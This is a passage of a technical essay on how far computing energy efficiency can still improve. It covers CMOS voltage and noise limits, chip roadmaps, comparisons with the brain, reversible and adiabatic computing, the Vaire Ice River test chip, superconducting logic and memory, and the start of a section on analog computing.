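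Frank and Edwards's thermal-noise argument is weaker than it sounds. They apply the noise limit to a single channel, the strip of silicon that carries a transistor's current. At 0.245 V a channel has about 27 kT of energy, which they place in a "danger zone". But the whole node has nearly 10,000 kT at that voltage, so noise is very unlikely to flip its signal. Frank and Edwards say only that fluctuations in the channel could affect a device on short timescales, and they leave open how far designers could go. If channels can tolerate the noise, Frank and Edwards's chart allows a 50-fold gain, but at a speed too slow for most uses.

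Both estimates cover only transistors and wires, but the rest of a chip's design matters as much. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the leader in 2022, which does about 42,000 times as many operations per joule. They attribute a factor of 200 to better devices and a factor of 208 to better architecture, meaning everything above the level of the device. Architecture has continued to contribute since then. Rubin came four years after the H100 and is 3.4 times as efficient at 8 bits, whereas on the roadmap, node energy takes fifteen years to halve.

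Rubin's 51 fJ per 4-bit operation also gives a rough idea of how much architecture can still contribute. At 490 aJ per node, that would be enough for about 105 nodes, or some 630 transistor switches, if none of it went to memory. This is well inside the 30 to 3,000 range that Ho and colleagues use, so the two analyses are compatible on the number of switches and differ only on the energy per switch.

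With 300 switches per operation and the 40 aJ node, the limit would be about 5×10¹⁴ FP4/J, or 26 times Rubin's efficiency. With the minimum of 30 switches, it would be 5×10¹⁵, almost exactly Ho and colleagues' figure. The device energies in Frank and Edwards's analysis therefore don't rule out a 200-fold improvement, but reaching it would take a chip that runs at a third of today's voltage and contains only bare multipliers, most of whose transistors stay idle in each operation. A factor of about 25 seems a better central guess for conventional transistors whose wiring shrinks no faster than the roadmap projects. An improvement much above 100-fold probably needs a much smaller transistor as well.

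Some published improvement factors don't measure how much CMOS itself can improve. Mamaluy and colleagues aim for 1 to 100 fJ per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below today's systems, and conclude that better digital switches alone can't get there. They start from 10 to 100 pJ per operation for GPUs and similar chips, far more than the energy implied by the peak efficiency on NVIDIA's data sheet. By the data sheet's figures, Rubin's 4-bit operations are already within the target range. *Maps for Energy Efficiency in Computing* (Shankar, 2023) estimates that microelectronics has room to improve by a factor of up to 100 million. One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses more energy than the Landauer limit for one bit by about that factor, so the estimate is best read as the distance to the limits of physics, not as a claim that CMOS could reach them.

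### What newer roadmaps and IBM's process add

Roadmaps published since 2022 project many more years of denser chips, but less improvement in energy efficiency. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), the May 2026 roadmap from the Belgian chip research institute imec runs from today's "2 nanometre" generation to a "2 angstrom" one around 2041. These names stopped describing physical dimensions years ago. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030. After that, increases in density have to come mainly from stacking the two types of transistor in each CMOS logic gate on top of each other.

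Stacking transistors saves area more readily than energy. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, the goal for successive generations of stacked transistors is to keep performance constant while limiting the rise in power density. Frank and Edwards found the same problem in the older roadmap. Its density figures would allow 14.6 times as much computation per unit of chip area by 2037, but efficiency only doubles. A GPU that did that much computation would give off about 5,600 W from the area that now gives off 700 W. To keep power constant, a processor core would have to slow from 3.18 GHz to 440 MHz.

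In June 2026, IBM announced a "nanostack" process of this stacked kind, which it calls 0.7 nm. IBM has described the energy saving inconsistently. Its *What is a nanostack?* projects 70% less energy than IBM's 2 nm process, which would make chips 3.3 times as efficient. The press release from IBM (2026) claims "70 percent greater energy efficiency", which would literally mean 1.7 times as efficient. ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology* supports the first reading, reporting that designers can choose either 70% less power at the same speed or 50% more speed at the same power.

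The comparison is with a process that IBM announced in 2021, several generations earlier. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* gives the expected order as 2 nm, 1.4 nm, 1 nm and 0.7 nm. A 70% saving over those three steps is equivalent to 33% at each step. TSMC's N2 process uses 24 to 35% less power than its predecessor, N3E, according to Semiconductor Digest. IBM is therefore projecting that ordinary progress will continue at about the upper end of its recent rate.

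Even this may not carry over to whole chips. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) points out that the projection uses transistor-level measurements. So far IBM has shown working inverters, the simplest logic gates, and it says production is at least five years away. It still has to find a bonding layer that lets heat out of the stack. IBM tested the transistors at 0.65 V and measured a swing of 68 to 70 millivolts per decade, so the process is still subject to the constraint on voltage. Its gate pitch is 42 to 45 nm, compared with 45 to 48 nm for IBM's 2 nm process, and is still far above the 10 nm implied by Ho and colleagues' midpoint.

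If the full 70% reached the chip, it would be a larger saving than in the 2022 roadmap, which has energy falling by only half by 2037. Rubin is a 3 nm chip. If a successor gained TSMC's saving from the step to 2 nm and then IBM's projected saving, it would be four to five times as efficient in the early 2030s, with no change in architecture. That would leave a further factor of about 2 out of Frank and Edwards's 8, and about 50 out of the 240 that Ho and colleagues' limit allows.

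### The brain as a comparison

Frank and Edwards also compare chips with the human brain. They assume 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing 0.7 times a second on average, which makes 7×10¹⁴ synapse firings a second. The brain uses about 20 W, so each firing takes 28.6 fJ. They compare this with 253 fJ for an 8-bit operation on the H100 and conclude that the chip is only about 8 times less efficient. Since they also think CMOS can become 8 times more efficient, its limit would roughly match the brain's efficiency.

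Their figure of 253 fJ per operation for the H100 is wrong, however. At 700 W and 3.96×10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip uses 177 fJ per operation; 253 fJ would be right for a chip drawing 1,000 W. That speed is also the advertised one, which counts skipped operations. The dense speed, which excludes them, is half as high and gives 354 fJ.

| Operation | Energy (fJ) | Multiple of a synapse firing |
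|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, dense | 354 | 12 |
| H100, 8-bit, with sparsity | 177 | 6 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, dense | 103 | 3.6 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, dense | 51 | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues' limit, 4-bit | 0.2 | 0.007 |

Four-bit arithmetic may be the fairer comparison, since Ho and colleagues note that existing estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at about four bits. At that precision, Rubin's energy efficiency is within a factor of two of the brain's, at least when its arithmetic units are fully used.

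If the brain were close to a limit that also applied to chips, the estimate of Ho and colleagues would be more than a hundred times too optimistic. But this is weak evidence against the estimate, because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a synapse firing is equivalent to, and the 20 W also keeps the cells alive. The brain's signals also take more energy because nerve fibres are long and thick compared with the wires between neighbouring transistors, which gives them a large capacitance. According to Shankar, a neuron's voltage swings between −70 and +40 mV, a much smaller range than a chip uses. If all of the 28.6 fJ went into charging a capacitance through those 110 mV, the capacitance would be 2.4 pF, as much as in more than a centimetre of on-chip wire. The comparison is therefore little guide to the minimum for short wires.

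Shankar's slides describe the synapse as operating close to the thermodynamic limit. Frank and Edwards estimate 6.7 million kT per firing, so that description could be true of the individual molecular steps at most.

### How many years remain

If efficiency grows at a constant annual rate r, it will reach its limit in ln H / ln(1 + r) years, where the headroom H is the factor by which it can still improve. The table starts from Rubin in 2026 and uses three historical rates: the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips, Koomey's doubling every 2.7 years, and the 23.6% a year at which devices alone improved between ASCI Red and Frontier.

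| Headroom | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years | At 23.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (roadmap to 2037) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 (Frank and Edwards, to thermal noise) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 26 (the two analyses combined) | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 48 (Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation low) | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 240 (Ho and colleagues) | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| 1,200 (Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation high) | 21 | 28 | 33 |

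If CMOS efficiency can still improve 240-fold, it would therefore reach its limit between 2042 and 2052. If it can improve only 26-fold, it would do so between 2036 and 2041. Because efficiency grows exponentially, a fivefold error in the limit shifts the date by only 5 to 8 years.

The top two rows cover only devices. About half of past progress came from architecture, so overall efficiency could rise by more than a factor of 2 or 8 before devices stop improving. The columns also assume a constant pace until the limit, but the roadmap projects a factor of 2 in fifteen years, which is under 5% a year, compared with nearly 24% in the past. Progress usually gets harder near a limit, so these numbers are better read as the earliest plausible dates for reaching each limit.

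A US Department of Energy roadmap cited by Mamaluy and colleagues sets more ambitious targets. It aims to improve the efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold over a decade and 1,000-fold over two. The first target requires efficiency to improve by 58% a year, a pace last seen before 2000. The second requires 41% a year, which is about the present pace for AI chips, but it would bring efficiency to four times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for CMOS, so reaching it would probably require a different kind of machine.

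### How earlier predictions fared

Engineers have often predicted limits that didn't appear when expected. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap forecast that leakage would account for most of processors' power use by the end of the decade. The forecast was reasonable because leakage had grown from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. But Ho and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which switching still used most of the power, and a 2014 study that found leakage below 2%. Designers had stopped lowering the threshold voltage, and FinFETs then cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

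Frank's 2005 estimate of at most 10¹⁰ FLOP/J also proved too low for CMOS, whatever its merits for the transistors of the time. Supercomputers have since exceeded it several times over.

The predicted end of shrinking has also kept moving later. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the IRDS expected traditional scaling to end around 2024. The 2022 edition of the IRDS moved the slowdown to about 2028, and imec now expects the gate pitch to keep shrinking until 2030. These forecasts measure slightly different things, but each put the end four to seven years after the forecast was made. Huiming Bu of IBM says in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) that "we've heard many times that scaling is reaching its limits". IBM wants to license its new process, but the earlier forecasts support Bu's remark.

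Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm. It predicts that GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. NVIDIA lists its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 1.3×10¹⁴, just inside that range. Rubin reached this speed partly by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package, which the model doesn't allow for. NVIDIA also no longer mainly tries to improve 32-bit speed, so a plateau there would be weak evidence about 4-bit efficiency.

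Optimistic forecasts can also be wrong. According to More Than Moore, no manufacturer has yet reached the density of 333 million transistors per square millimetre that IBM reported for its 2 nm process in 2021. The densest processes in More Than Moore's comparison, including one that the Japanese company Rapidus licensed from IBM, have about 237 million. IBM's energy projections for 0.7 nm may also be too optimistic.

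The forecasts that failed early mostly treated the transistor's design as fixed, and engineers then changed its shape. Voltage has been much harder to reduce, because flat transistors, FinFETs and nanosheets all face the same limit of 60 millivolts per decade. The roadmap's factor of 2 could easily turn out too low, as earlier roadmaps did. A factor of 200 is harder to believe without a new kind of switch, because it requires about a third of today's voltage as well as much smaller transistors and wires.

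## Reversible computing

A computer that returned most of its signal energy to the power supply could exceed the efficiency limits estimated for ordinary CMOS, and the Landauer limit would not apply as long as the computer erased no information. Such a machine needs logic whose outputs determine its inputs, and circuits that change their voltages gradually enough to recover the energy.

Reversible logic and energy-recovering circuits achieve little without each other. Reversible logic built from ordinary CMOS gates still turns CV² into heat each time a signal rises and falls, and an energy-recovering circuit can't recover energy from a bit that the logic erases.

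### Computing, copying and uncomputing

An AND gate erases nothing if it also passes on its inputs. The Toffoli gate does this and records the AND in a third bit:

$$(a,\; b,\; c) \;\rightarrow\; (a,\; b,\; c \oplus ab).$$

The gate flips c only when a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Applying the gate a second time restores c, so the gate is its own inverse. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that such gates can compute any reversible function, given some spare bits, with only a constant factor more gates than ordinary logic.

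Each gate needs a fresh bit for its result, so a long computation fills the memory with intermediate results that would release heat if erased. In 1973, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a way to avoid erasing them by computing the answer, copying it into blank memory, and then running the whole computation backwards.

Suppose a machine computes a AND b AND c, with all three inputs equal to 1. It has two scratch bits, s and t, and a bit r for the answer.

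| Step | s | t | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a AND b into s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write s AND c into t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy t into r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the gate that wrote t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the gate that wrote s | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The copying step erases nothing because r is known to be 0 beforehand. At the end, only the inputs and the answer remain, and the scratch bits are ready for the next computation. This takes four Toffoli gates and a copy instead of two gates. The machine may still have to erase the inputs and the answer eventually, but the energy needed for that depends on their size, not on the length of the computation.

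### Trading time against memory

In this simple form, uncomputing doubles the time and requires enough memory to hold every intermediate result. The memory is the bigger problem, because an H100 that kept one 16-bit result from each operation would fill about two million gigabytes every second.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by clearing up in stages. Divide the computation into segments, and store a checkpoint, a copy of the machine's whole state, at the end of each. To keep only the second checkpoint, the machine runs segment 1, runs segment 2, and then runs segment 1 backwards to remove the first checkpoint. That makes three runs for two segments. The machine can treat this pair as one long segment and apply the same procedure to pairs of pairs, and so on. If it groups k segments at a time and does this at n levels, then

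$$k^n \text{ segments take } (2k-1)^n \text{ runs and at most } n(k-1)+1 \text{ checkpoints}.$$

For a computation of 1,024 segments, the options include:

| Group size k | Levels n | Runs per segment | Checkpoints in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 2 | 3.9 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 58 | 11 |

Clearing up the history within each segment roughly doubles these times again. Bennett showed more generally that a computation with T steps and S bits of memory can run reversibly in about T^(1+ε) steps and S log T memory, for any positive ε. The constant factor in the memory grows quickly as ε shrinks. A machine with S bits has only 2^S states, so it must finish within 2^S steps or loop forever. Log T is therefore at most about S, which is why Demaine and colleagues describe the memory overhead as quadratic. They also cite methods that use less memory but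 exponentially more time.

Extra steps also use energy, because every real circuit loses some when it switches. A scheme with 58 times as many steps saves energy only if each step uses less than 1/58 as much as an ordinary step. Demaine and colleagues consider the overhead of these general conversions too high. They add that in a machine with limited memory, storing more intermediate results only delays erasure.

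Their own approach is to redesign algorithms one at a time and allow some erasure, measuring the number of bits erased as well as the time and memory used. Loops, conditional statements, function calls and memory management can all work without erasing anything if they use a constant factor more time and memory. The results for whole algorithms vary. Breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point, can run reversibly with at most a constant-factor increase in time and memory. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of V places, normally needs memory for V² numbers, but its reversible form needs memory for V³. For a thousand places, that is an increase from a million numbers to a billion.

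### The overhead for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which suits reversible computing. The machine computes each number in the result by adding products a × b to a running sum. As long as a and b stay in memory, it can undo an addition by subtracting the same product. A reversible circuit could compute the product in scratch memory, add it to the sum and then uncompute it. That takes two multiplications and one addition instead of one of each, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. The overhead may be somewhat larger, since reversible adders also have to clear their carry bits. The scratch memory doesn't grow with the size of the matrices.

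Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and leaves n² results. If the machine later erases those results at 16 bits each, it erases 8/n bits per operation. For n = 4,096 this is 0.002 bits, about 1/4,000 of the 8 bits per operation used in Forethought's estimate.

Demaine and colleagues analysed a closely related problem, finding shortest routes through a series of matrix multiplications in which addition replaces multiplication and picking the smaller number replaces addition. The conventional version erases on the order of V³ numbers in each multiplication, while their partly reversible version erases only V², and its time and memory grow at the same rate as the conventional version's.

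Rounding complicates this for floating-point numbers. If an addition drops the last digits of the sum, subtracting the product doesn't restore the old value exactly. A circuit can avoid the loss by keeping the exact sum and rounding once at the end. For 4-bit floating-point numbers that share one scale factor, a 21-bit register can hold the exact sum of 4,096 products. FP16 would need more than 90 bits, so low precision makes reversible arithmetic much easier.

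The factor of two covers only the arithmetic. A whole chip would also have to fetch data and control its circuits without erasing much information. Frank and Edwards list a detailed accounting for a matrix multiplier among their next steps.

### Recovering the energy of a signal

An ordinary gate wastes energy because it connects a wire to a supply already at the full voltage V, so the current flows through a large voltage difference. If the supply instead starts at the wire's voltage and rises gradually, the difference stays small. Delivering the charge CV evenly over a time τ takes a current of CV/τ, and the heat released in the resistance R is

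$$E = I^2R\,\tau = \left(\frac{CV}{\tau}\right)^2 R\,\tau = \frac{RC}{\tau}\,CV^2.$$

Abrupt switching releases ½CV² as heat, so the ramp reduces the heat by a factor of τ/2RC, or ten for a ramp lasting 20RC. The formula is accurate only when τ is much longer than RC, since the loss from a very short ramp approaches ½CV². Lowering the supply just as gradually returns the charge with the same small loss. Researchers at MIT, Caltech, Xerox and elsewhere pioneered this technique, called adiabatic switching, between the late 1970s and the early 1990s.

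An adiabatic chip could achieve a tenfold saving with a clock about as fast as those of today's chips. The logic node in the 2037 roadmap has a capacitance of about 670 attofarads. With a transistor resistance of 10 kilohms, chosen here for illustration, RC is about 7 picoseconds and a ramp of 20RC lasts 0.13 nanoseconds. A full cycle of rising, holding, falling and holding then takes 0.54 nanoseconds, about one clock tick of an H100. In an ordinary chip, signals pass through a long chain of gates within one tick, but each gate in an adiabatic chain has to wait for its own ramp. Each calculation therefore takes many cycles to finish, although the chip can start a new one every cycle.

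The supply also has to take the charge back. A resonator can do this by passing energy back and forth between a coil and the circuit's capacitance. A simple resonator produces a smooth wave, but the logic needs flat stretches between the ramps so that one gate can hold its output while the next gate uses it. Sandia National Laboratories patented a resonator that adds several waves together to make this shape. In a simulation with a simple load, its quality factor was about 3,000, meaning it lost about 0.2% of its stored energy in each cycle. Frank and Edwards say the design still needs a prototype and a simulation with a more detailed load.

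The energy in a clock signal is the easiest to recover because the signal alternates in a fixed pattern. According to Demaine and colleagues, AMD has used a resonant clock in its processors since October 2012, reducing the processors' overall energy use by 24%.

Recovering energy from signals that carry data is harder. To drain a wire gradually, the circuit must connect it to a voltage ramp that starts at the wire's present voltage. If it connects a wire at V to a supply at 0, the charge rushes across and its energy becomes heat. The correct ramp depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, so other bits must still determine that value when the circuit drains the wire. A machine can uncompute a bit under exactly the same condition, so full energy recovery requires logic that erases nothing.

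Frank and Edwards report simulations of shift registers, circuits that pass bits along a row, for two of Sandia's older manufacturing processes. The energy loss fell to about 2 attojoules per transistor, although each wire stored at least 16,000 attojoules. The designs never connected two points at different voltages.

### Leakage sets the best speed

Making the ramp longer saves energy only up to a point, because the transistors leak for as long as the operation lasts. If the leakage is equivalent to a resistance R_off across the supply, the energy of an operation is

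$$E(\tau) = \frac{RC}{\tau}\,CV^2 + \frac{V^2}{R_{\text{off}}}\,\tau.$$

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$\tau_{\text{best}} = C\sqrt{R\,R_{\text{off}}}, \qquad E_{\min} = 2CV^2\sqrt{\frac{R}{R_{\text{off}}}}.$$

If R_off is a million times R, the most efficient ramp lasts 1,000RC and the circuit uses 1/250 of the energy of abrupt switching. Reducing leakage by a factor of 100 would cut energy use another tenfold, but the most efficient speed would also be ten times slower. At the most efficient speed, leakage accounts for half of the energy, so Frank and Edwards let it reach 50% of total power in their adiabatic designs, compared with 10% in their conventional ones.

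### The modelled gain of 400

Frank and Edwards applied such a model to the transistors in the IRDS roadmap. Their results for the 2037 generation are energies per switching of a logic node, including leakage:

| Supply voltage | Conventional (aJ) | Adiabatic (aJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, about 0.6 V | 240 | 0.76 | 320 |
| 0.245 V | 40 | 0.099 | 400 |

The most often cited figure is the 400-fold gain at 0.245 V. Compared with a conventional chip at the standard voltage, the gain is about 2,400-fold. But conventional logic could also run at a still lower voltage, where it would use about 10 aJ, and the adiabatic circuit's gain over that is only 100-fold.

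The signal still has its full energy of nearly 10,000 kT, so thermal noise is no more likely to cause errors than in a conventional circuit at the same voltage. Only about 24 kT of that energy becomes heat. This is still well above the Landauer limit and close to the 25 kT in Norton's example of a reliable step, so the estimate doesn't depend on Norton being wrong.

The adiabatic advantage depends on how much power the chip uses. Frank and Edwards calculated the 400-fold gain for a die, a single piece of silicon, that releases only 0.01 W. In an adiabatic circuit, the energy per operation is proportional to speed, so power is proportional to the square of speed. Halving the power slows the circuit by about 30%, whereas a conventional chip loses half its output. The advantage therefore shrinks as power rises and grows as power falls, until leakage dominates.

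For the transistors of 2022 at their standard voltage, the model gives a maximum gain of 21 at 0.18 W per square centimetre. An H100 releases about 80 W per square centimetre. If the square-root relationship held over that range, the gain would shrink by a factor of 21, to about 1, which is no advantage. Adiabatic logic is thus a poor way to make present kinds of chip faster, and is better suited to chips in which a very large number of transistors each do a little work.

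Frank and Edwards call their results preliminary. The model leaves out the current that leaks through the insulation under each gate, and it assumes that noise within the transistor's channel isn't yet a problem. It also counts switching events rather than useful operations, so if uncomputing doubles the number of events, the gain falls from 400 to 200.

### The Ice River chip

Measured savings are much smaller so far. Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, has built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with a resonator. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Frank considers it the first chip to do so. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* describes it as a 22 nm CMOS chip with a data frequency of 500 MHz.

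Vaire measured a "recovery factor", which is the energy an ordinary abrupt supply would use to drive a circuit divided by the energy the resonator used. A factor above 1 means a net energy saving.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The result for the adder matches the saving of about 30% that Science News reports. One of Quantum Zeitgeist's headings gives the 1.77 as "177 Fold", which is 100 times too high.

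The capacitor array performs no logic, but driving it took 56% of the ordinary energy. This suggests that much of the remaining loss occurs in the resonator and its driver. If so, better reversible gates alone would not bring the chip close to the modelled gains. Vaire also had to distribute the ramps across the chip without amplifiers, because amplifiers would waste energy, and the waveform becomes distorted along the way.

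A saving of 29% is about what TSMC gets from one new generation of ordinary transistors, and Ice River uses a process several generations behind those of current AI chips. Ice River is valuable as evidence that the method works in standard silicon. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the result was exciting but that such chips would take a long time to become mainstream. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thought Vaire had come closer than anyone before it to making a useful reversible chip. Both were commenting on Vaire's results, not reporting tests of their own.

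Vaire wants its next chip to run at 1 GHz. Halving the duration of the ramps doubles the resistive loss in the logic, but small coils often lose a smaller share of their energy per cycle at higher frequencies, so the recovery factor could rise or fall. The company plans to keep the reversible logic inside the chip and give the chip a conventional interface so customers can use their existing software.

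### Superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current without resistance, so a current in a closed loop keeps flowing. The magnetic flux through such a loop comes in whole multiples of a unit, Φ₀ = 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ webers, and a circuit can store a bit as the presence or absence of one unit. The switches are Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. Current up to a critical value can cross a junction without any voltage.

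When one unit of flux crosses a junction carrying a current I, the supply delivers energy IΦ₀. At 15 microamperes, that is 3×10⁻²⁰ J, far below the energy of a CMOS signal but nearly 800 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K, the liquid-helium temperature at which these circuits usually run. The energies in this part exclude cooling, which would multiply them by 71 even with an ideal refrigerator.

Adiabatic flux logic reduces the loss by avoiding sudden jumps. Its basic device, the quantum flux parametron, begins each operation with one stable state. A slowly rising current splits this into two states, one for 0 and one for 1, and a weak input current determines which one the device settles into. In 2013, Takeuchi, Yamanashi and Yoshikawa measured that such logic dissipated 10 zeptojoules (10⁻²⁰ J), about 250 times the limit at 4.2 K. Counting the energy for ideal refrigeration raises this to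 0.7 aJ, close to the 0.76 aJ that Frank and Edwards calculate for adiabatic CMOS at standard voltage.

Newer designs might get closer to the limit. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated a pair of coupled flux parametrons performing NAND, an AND followed by a NOT. Their gate keeps one of its two inputs, so it loses only half a bit and needs at least 0.35 kT. The simulated operations typically used 10 to 100 times their minimum energy. One version waits for the circuit to settle after each change. A faster version instead uses the circuit's momentum to carry it into the right state, and made fewer errors without using more energy. The simulations covered only a single gate, and nobody has yet shown that a large circuit could control such motion precisely.

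### Moving bits for less than the Landauer limit

In December 2025, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Stony Brook University reported an actual circuit that used less than kT ln 2 per step. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, about 13 mm around. Each bit is a vortex, a small whirl of current carrying one unit of magnetic flux, and a steady supply current pushes the vortices around the ring.

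All 256 junctions share the supply current, so each vortex that passes a junction uses energy equal to that current times Φ₀, divided by 256. This is below the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, if the current is less than about 20 nanoamperes per junction, or 5 microamperes in total. The ring stayed below this limit at up to 1.4 billion laps a second. A vortex passes all 256 junctions in each lap, so a lap can use up to 256 times the Landauer limit.

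The result doesn't conflict with Landauer's argument, because moving a bit erases nothing. The ring isn't yet a reversible computer, because it performs no logic. The measured energy also doesn't include the energy lost in the resistors that feed current to the junctions.

Tolpygo and colleagues also built a ring that contained nSQUIDs, pairs of junctions designed for reversible logic. It needed at least 16 times the limit per step. They think the vortices slow down in the nSQUID sections and speed up in the plain ones, and that energy barriers between the sections add to the loss. This mismatch between sections may be avoidable. Magnetic flux trapped near the circuit also changed the result from one cooling to the next.

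### Superconducting memory

Memory may be the biggest practical weakness of superconducting computers. Golod, Morlet-Decarnin and Krasnov (2023), in *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory*, call the lack of dense memory one of the main bottlenecks. Their memory cell, which they describe as a milestone, measures 1 by 1 micrometre. At that size, the cells for a model with 65 billion 4-bit parameters would cover 0.26 square metres, the area of more than 300 H100 chips.

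A memory that stores bits in superconducting vortices could use very little energy. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied single vortices in a niobium film at 4.2 K. Defects in the film create pairs of resting places a few nanometres apart, which can represent 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor on a probe tip tracked it to within about 0.3 nanometres. They calculated the work done in each cycle from the force on the vortex and the delay in its motion. In the best case, a full cycle under a strong drive took about four times the Landauer limit.

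The figure reported in the news, five times the limit, comes from a simulation. The experiment didn't erase anything, because its steady back-and-forth drive always moved the vortex from a known position. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated a true erasure, in which the vortex starts on a random side, and got about five times the limit at 150,000 operations a second. They expect about ten times the limit at 250 MHz, the highest speed they think such a memory could reach.

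In the pairs of resting places that needed the least energy, heat alone moved the vortex across the barrier several thousand times a second, so a bit would last less than a millisecond. In the model, another pair would hold a bit for about 12 days, but moving the vortex between its two resting places took more work. The estimate also leaves out the circuits that write and read the bit.

Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration considerably shrinks the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2×10⁻²² J, about 1/2,400,000 of the energy of a 2022 CMOS logic node. Including the energy used by an ideal refrigerator raises that fraction to about 1/34,000, and real refrigerators would reduce the advantage further.

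Researchers at MIT reported a different kind of cell in November 2026. Mullen (2026), in *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy*, says it combines superconducting and magnetic layers and keeps its data without power. According to InternetUA's *Сендвіч із магнітних шарів. Вчені створили енергоощадну надпровідну пам’ять для квантових комп’ютерів* (2026), the team still has to shrink the cells, combine them into dense arrays and work out how much energy they would save.

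### More hardware for the same output

Even a reversible chip that worked as modelled might not be worth buying. Adiabatic circuits save energy by switching slowly, so each circuit does less work over its lifetime. While leakage is small, energy per operation is inversely proportional to the switching time τ, so cutting it to a tenth means running each circuit at a tenth of the speed. The same output then takes ten times as many circuits, and ten times the output from the original power takes a hundred times as many.

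Suppose that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a computation and hardware the rest, and that an adiabatic machine initially matches the conventional one in price, speed and energy use. Slowing it by a factor k changes the relative cost of the computation to

$$0.9\,k + \frac{0.1}{k}.$$

Halving the energy by running at half speed (k = 2) raises the total cost by 85%, and cutting it to a tenth by running ten times slower makes the computation nine times as expensive. Slowing down reduces the total cost only while electricity costs more than hardware. For the tenfold slowdown to match today's total cost, the circuits would have to cost about a ninth as much as they do now.

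This calculation is too pessimistic if the extra transistors would otherwise sit idle. Only a small share of the transistors in a conventional chip can switch in each tick without overheating the chip, and that share is shrinking because transistor density is rising faster than energy efficiency. Adiabatic logic could keep far more of them in use.

Frank and Edwards's figures imply that an adiabatic die of 2037 using 0.01 W, at 0.099 aJ per event, would switch roughly 10¹⁷ nodes a second. A conventional 700 W chip of the same generation, at 240 aJ per event, would switch 2.9×10¹⁸. Matching it would take about 29 adiabatic dies, which together would use about 0.3 W, roughly 2,400 times less power. But with hardware at nine tenths of the cost of conventional computing, each adiabatic die would have to cost less than 1/26 as much as the conventional chip for the total cost to fall. The extra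 gates and memory for uncomputing would raise the number of dies further.

Stacking the dies would save space, since they give off so little heat. But Shrivastava points out that adding circuits to make up for their lower speed raises the cost. Using more circuits to save power would make sense first where power is scarcer than silicon, for instance in a data centre that already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, or for an owner who wants to keep a site's power use low enough to escape notice.

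## Analog, optical and noise-based computing

Reversible computers do exact digital arithmetic and are designed to recover the energy it uses. Analog computers instead represent a number directly by a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the brightness of a light beam. One wire can then do the work of many logic gates, but the arithmetic is no longer exact because noise limits how precise the number can be.

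### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

A grid of resistors can multiply a vector by a matrix in one step. Each row wire carries an input voltage V_j, and a resistor with conductance G_ij (the current it passes per volt) connects row j to column i. By Ohm's law, the resistor passes a current of G_ij V_j. Currents that meet in a column wire add up, so the column delivers

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij}V_j.$$

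With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 V and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the column current is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 microamperes. To represent negative weights, the circuit subtracts the current from a second column.

According to Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 240 transistors in digital CMOS but only one wire in an analog circuit. Multiplying them takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit and 4 to 8 in an analog one.

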